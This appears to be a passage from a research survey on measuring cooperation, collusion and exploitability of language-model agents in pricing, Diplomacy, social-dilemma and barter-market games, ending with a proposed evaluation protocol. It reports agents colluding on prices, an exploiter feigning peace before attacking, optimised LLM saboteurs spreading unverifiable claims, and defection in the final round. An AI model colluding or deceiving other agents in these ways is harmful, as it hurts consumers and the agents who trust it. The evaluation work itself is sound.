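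An evaluator can read a Q-learner's policy from a table, but a language model's action can depend on any part of its prompt. In the pricing game, the prompt described the market and sometimes added a hint about strategy. It also included the prices, sales and profits of up to 100 earlier rounds and the model's notes to itself from the previous round. With two sellers and four prices each, a round has 16 possible outcomes, so the prices from 100 rounds alone allow about 10¹²⁰ different histories.

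A model's name therefore doesn't identify the policy. The table shows three versions of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing a copy of itself. The competitive payoff is again 0.22 and the monopoly payoff 0.34. The payoffs have only two decimals, so the percentages could be off by several points.

| Earlier play shown in the prompt | Hint about strategy | Average payoff | Collusion Index |
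|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.23 | 8% |
| Against a robustly colluding Q-learning policy | None | 0.30 | 67% |
| Against a robustly colluding Q-learning policy | Keep profit high even if the rival best-responds | 0.24 | 17% |

The last two versions differ only by a two-sentence hint, and removing it eliminates most of the collusion. Collusion also depends on the model version. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its rival did. The prompt template also mentions price wars as a reason not to always undercut the rival, so some of the collusion may come from the instructions.

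### Sixteen answers per state

Luo and colleagues estimate a model's policy at the start of play and then compute a best response to it:

1. Let the model play a practice opponent until prices stay the same for ten rounds in a row, and keep the record of this play in the prompt. Versions without a history skip this step.
2. Delete the model's notes, which concern the practice opponent, and add the hint if there is one.
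3. Treat the last round's two prices as the state, and send the same prompt 16 times for each state.
4. Use the share of answers that name each price as its probability.
5. Find the best response to these probabilities by value iteration.

With four prices, this takes 256 answers per strategy. With the 15 prices of the Q-learning experiments, it would take 3,600.

Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate. An action that the model takes 5% of the time will be missing from 44% of such samples. Small errors can also change the computed best response. Suppose a model in the standing game plays tit-for-tat but forgives a defection with probability 0.25. From CC, steady cooperation is a best response if this probability is below about 0.298. But in about 37% of samples, the model will forgive at least five times out of 16, which puts the estimate above the threshold. Value iteration then returns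 a responder that keeps defecting, and the model's value appears to drop from 60 to 43.5 or less. With 500 answers per state, this mistake would occur less than 1% of the time.

Treating the last round as the whole state is riskier, because the prompt still contains the full history. For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it cooperates whenever the prompt contains a long record of mutual cooperation followed by one round of any kind. The evaluator would therefore mistake it for always-cooperate and predict that a permanent defector earns 98 from CC. In an actual match, the defector would earn about 29.4, less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

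More answers per state would not correct this second error, so the evaluator has to play the computed responder against the live model and report what both players earn. Luo and colleagues report no such matches. Their robustness scores for language models are therefore predictions from a simplified policy.

### Fifty rounds of pricing

For the meta-game, Luo and colleagues chose six versions of GPT-5 mini with different histories and hints. Every pair played 40 games of 50 rounds from random starting prices. The cost of querying the models limited the agents to four possible prices.

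Two versions did best. The first, the "plain strategy", is the version in the table above that had seen play against a Q-learning policy and had no hint. The second, the "predicting strategy", had seen play against tit-for-tat, and its hint suggested predicting the rival's strategy and best-responding to it. The table gives the average payoff of the strategy in each row.

| Strategy | Against predicting | Against plain |
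|---|---|---|
| Predicting | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Luo and colleagues report two pure equilibria and describe the payoffs as close to perfect collusion. On the Collusion Index, the payoffs range from about 58% to 75%, which is substantial but well short of full collusion. The table also suggests that each equilibrium has one seller using each strategy, because a seller earns more by using the other strategy than by copying its opponent's. This is uncertain, since the margins of error in the regret estimates are about 0.008, almost as large as the differences. The two strategies' advantage over the other four versions is much clearer, since those versions have regret of 0.047 to 0.059 per round, or at least 39 points on the index.

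Most versions behaved like Grim, and their notes often mentioned triggers and punishment. The exception was the predicting strategy, which kept trying high prices even after long periods of competition and gradually drew some rivals back towards cooperation. This persistence can leave it worse off than its rival, though. Against one of these rivals, it averaged 0.23 and the rival averaged 0.25.

A rival could profit more from these repeated offers by undercutting each one. The one-round estimate indicated that a best responder can exploit the predicting strategy. The meta-game couldn't test this threat because none of the six versions had been optimised to exploit another.

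The version without a history or a hint mostly failed to collude, although an earlier study by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had reported collusion with a similar prompt. Luo and colleagues used newer models because those from the earlier study were no longer available, so it is unclear whether the models or some detail of the set-up caused the different result. An evaluator who needs repeatable results should include at least one model whose weights are public.

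### Welfare Diplomacy and exploitation by coalitions

In larger games, an evaluator can't list the states and has to build an adversary by hand or train one. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, did this for a variant of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. In the original, when one player wins, all the others lose. In the variant, each player receives points every winter equal to the number of supply centres they control minus the number of military units they keep. Players try to collect as many points as possible over a fixed number of years, ten in most of the experiments. Disarming earns points but leaves a player's centres undefended.

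The first measure is Nash welfare in self-play, the product of all players' points per year. The seventh root puts it on the scale of a single player's points. If the players divide the 34 centres as evenly as possible and disarm in the first winter, six of them earn 5 points a year and one earns 4, so the root is about 4.84. Mukobi and colleagues use this plan as the upper limit.

The second measure is exploitability by coalitions. Let N be the set of players, π the policies they use in self-play, and 𝒞ᵏ a list of coalitions with k members each:

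$$E(\pi,\mathcal C^k)=\max_{C\in\mathcal C^k}\ \min_{i\in C}\Big[u_i\big(\pi_{N\setminus C},\pi^{\text{Exp}}_C\big)-u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

The bracket is how many points per year member i gains when the coalition C switches to an exploiting policy and everyone else continues as before. The formula takes the smallest gain within each coalition and then the largest of these across coalitions. For example, if one pair gains 4 and 1 by defecting and another gains 2 each, the smallest gains are 1 and 2, so the score is 2. A positive score means that at least one coalition can deviate so that all its members gain.

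The exploiter switches between two policies. It starts as an ordinary GPT-4 agent and negotiates like the others. When the other players are down to ten units or three years have passed, it switches to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for the original game, and starts conquering. Once it holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it returns to the GPT-4 policy, disarms and collects points. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but that worked much less well.

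Mukobi and colleagues tested six models in five self-play games each. GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the models did not. A single exploiter could profit from the cooperative agents, which kept disarming while a neighbour was attacking and went on believing its peaceful assurances. For a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues prove that early disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium if the other players jointly punish anyone who breaks the peace, which the agents had not learned to do.

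Two exploiters together conquered more of the map than one but produced a lower score, because they had to share the centres and the formula counts only the less successful partner. The score therefore measures the temptation to defect, not the harm to the victims. The estimates are also noisy because each of the five coalitions of a given size played only one game, and taking the largest of five noisy gains tends to exaggerate the result. Still, the design measures both performance with partners and resistance to exploitation, which many later and larger studies of language models do not.

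### Cooperation rates across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Each type of game has its own measures, such as the share of cooperative moves in social dilemmas, the amount a player sends in trust games and the share it demands in bargaining. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters in random order, so that a word like "cooperate" could not influence the choice. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this.

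Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed greatly between versions, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso warns that a firm making the GPT upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but by the reported rates defections less than double, from about 50% to 94%. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference where the study allows a comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it.

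Comparisons between cheaper and leading models are less reliable, because the two groups faced different partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always-defect. The nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often if it meets fewer defectors, so the gap between Anthropic's cheaper models (about 40%) and its leading ones (about 70%) could come partly from the choice of partners. Partner choice doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

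Conditional rates like this one are more useful than the overall rate because an evaluator can use them to compute a best response. The table shows the results of applying the earlier reading procedure to the long-run payoffs of four models in the standing game. It represents each model as a simple policy that reacts only to the partner's last move.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Best response | Model and responder earn | Reading |
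|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Cooperate | 3.14 and 2.78 | Robust cooperation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | Cooperate | 3.74 and 1.88 | Extortion |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Defect | 0.99 and 1.04 | Competitive settling |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Defect | 0.78 and 1.89 | Exploitation |

These readings of the four models are only illustrative, because the rates pool ten different games and all opponents, and two numbers can't describe how a model reacts to a longer history. But the readings show that models with middling cooperation rates can have very different weaknesses. For example, a partner of Llama 3.3 70B would do best to defect, because the model cooperated more often after a defection.

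Knowing which round is last can also change how an agent plays. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through round 9 but never in round 10, when no one could punish it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the last round. Either way, an opponent can exploit them by waiting until round 10 to defect.

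The study mainly measures performance with partners. The fixed defectors give some evidence about exploitation, but they don't adapt to the model. The reported trial counts are inconsistent, with 54,560 for one part of the study and 51,906 for the whole. Estimates for individual leading models are very uncertain because each combination was run only once. Rates also changed so much between versions that none of these figures can safely be used to predict a successor's behavior.

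### Mechanisms and optimised attackers

Cooperation also depends on the rules the agents play under. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) summarizes *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues that tests models from six families in four social dilemmas. According to the summary, the benchmark compares four mechanisms: repeating the game, publishing reputations, allowing binding contracts, and offering a mediator that can act for the players. All the models reportedly defected without a mechanism, and contracts and mediation were the most effective at increasing cooperation.

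This doesn't contradict the high cooperation rates that Affonso found, because those games were repeated and *CoopEval* counts repetition as a mechanism. *CoopEval*'s results, as summarised, measure how well models do with one another under different rules. They don't show how much an opponent optimised against a particular model could gain.

Ng and Shen added such opponents to a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could cheat by accepting goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 saboteurs in three waves. They compared eight conditions by the total utility of the honest agents.

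Mediation scored highest, at 1,556, compared with 1,209 when agents could only communicate. If both traders delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. Contracts scored only 1,130 because agents often refused to sign them or broke them. Contracts were effective in *CoopEval* but not in this market.

The saboteurs in this comparison followed a fixed program. Ng and Shen then replaced them with language models and revised the attack prompt five times. The most harmful version reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350. Its saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about the traders' motives that nobody could check. They also flooded the market with proposals designed to waste the honest agents' time and goods. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived.

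Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. The evidence is thin because they ran each condition only once. The first attack prompt raised the honest agents' utility by 14.0%, so chance variation may be as large as the reported harm. By their definition, testing robustness also requires a comparison with an unprotected market under the same attack, but they used the optimised attacks only on the market with mediation. The design measures both resistance to hostile opponents and the honest agents' payoffs before saboteurs arrive. Both results apply to the market with its mechanism, not to how any one agent would perform elsewhere.

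### A minimum protocol

An evaluator can combine the useful parts of these designs. The numbers below are suggestions for a two-player repeated game with few actions.

1. Fix the policy. Record the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for what stays in the history. If any of these changes, repeat the evaluation.
2. Vary the prompt. Write at least three descriptions of the same game, with neutral action names in random order. Run games with a known last round and games without one, and report the worst result alongside the average.
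3. Choose the partners. Pair the model with a copy, with the same model under a different prompt, and with models from at least two other developers. When comparing models, give all of them the same partners equally often.
4. Add fixed probes. Use always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, plus a player that defects every other round, which exposes tit-for-two-tats. A player that defects for ten rounds and then cooperates shows whether the model can recover.
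5. Set the adversary's budget in advance. Estimate the policy from at least 100 answers per state, more if the best response is close to changing, and compute a best response. Also let another language model write an attack and revise it 20 times, once to maximise its own payoff and once to cause harm. Every policy should face the same number of queries, games and revisions. If the model's weights change between games, include a shaper, an opponent trained to influence that learning.
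6. Repeat the games with different random seeds. If average payoffs vary between games with a standard deviation of 1 per round, about 63 games per condition will detect a difference of 0.5 four times out of five. Replay the strongest attack in fresh games. In a market with many interacting agents, count each complete run as one observation.
7. Report both players' payoffs for every pairing, with margins of error, the competitive and cooperative benchmarks, and the adversary's budget. Add the model's cooperation rate after each type of round and the share of answers that broke the required format, because a model that can't follow the format may look uncooperative. Publish the transcripts, so that others can check the results after the developer withdraws the model.
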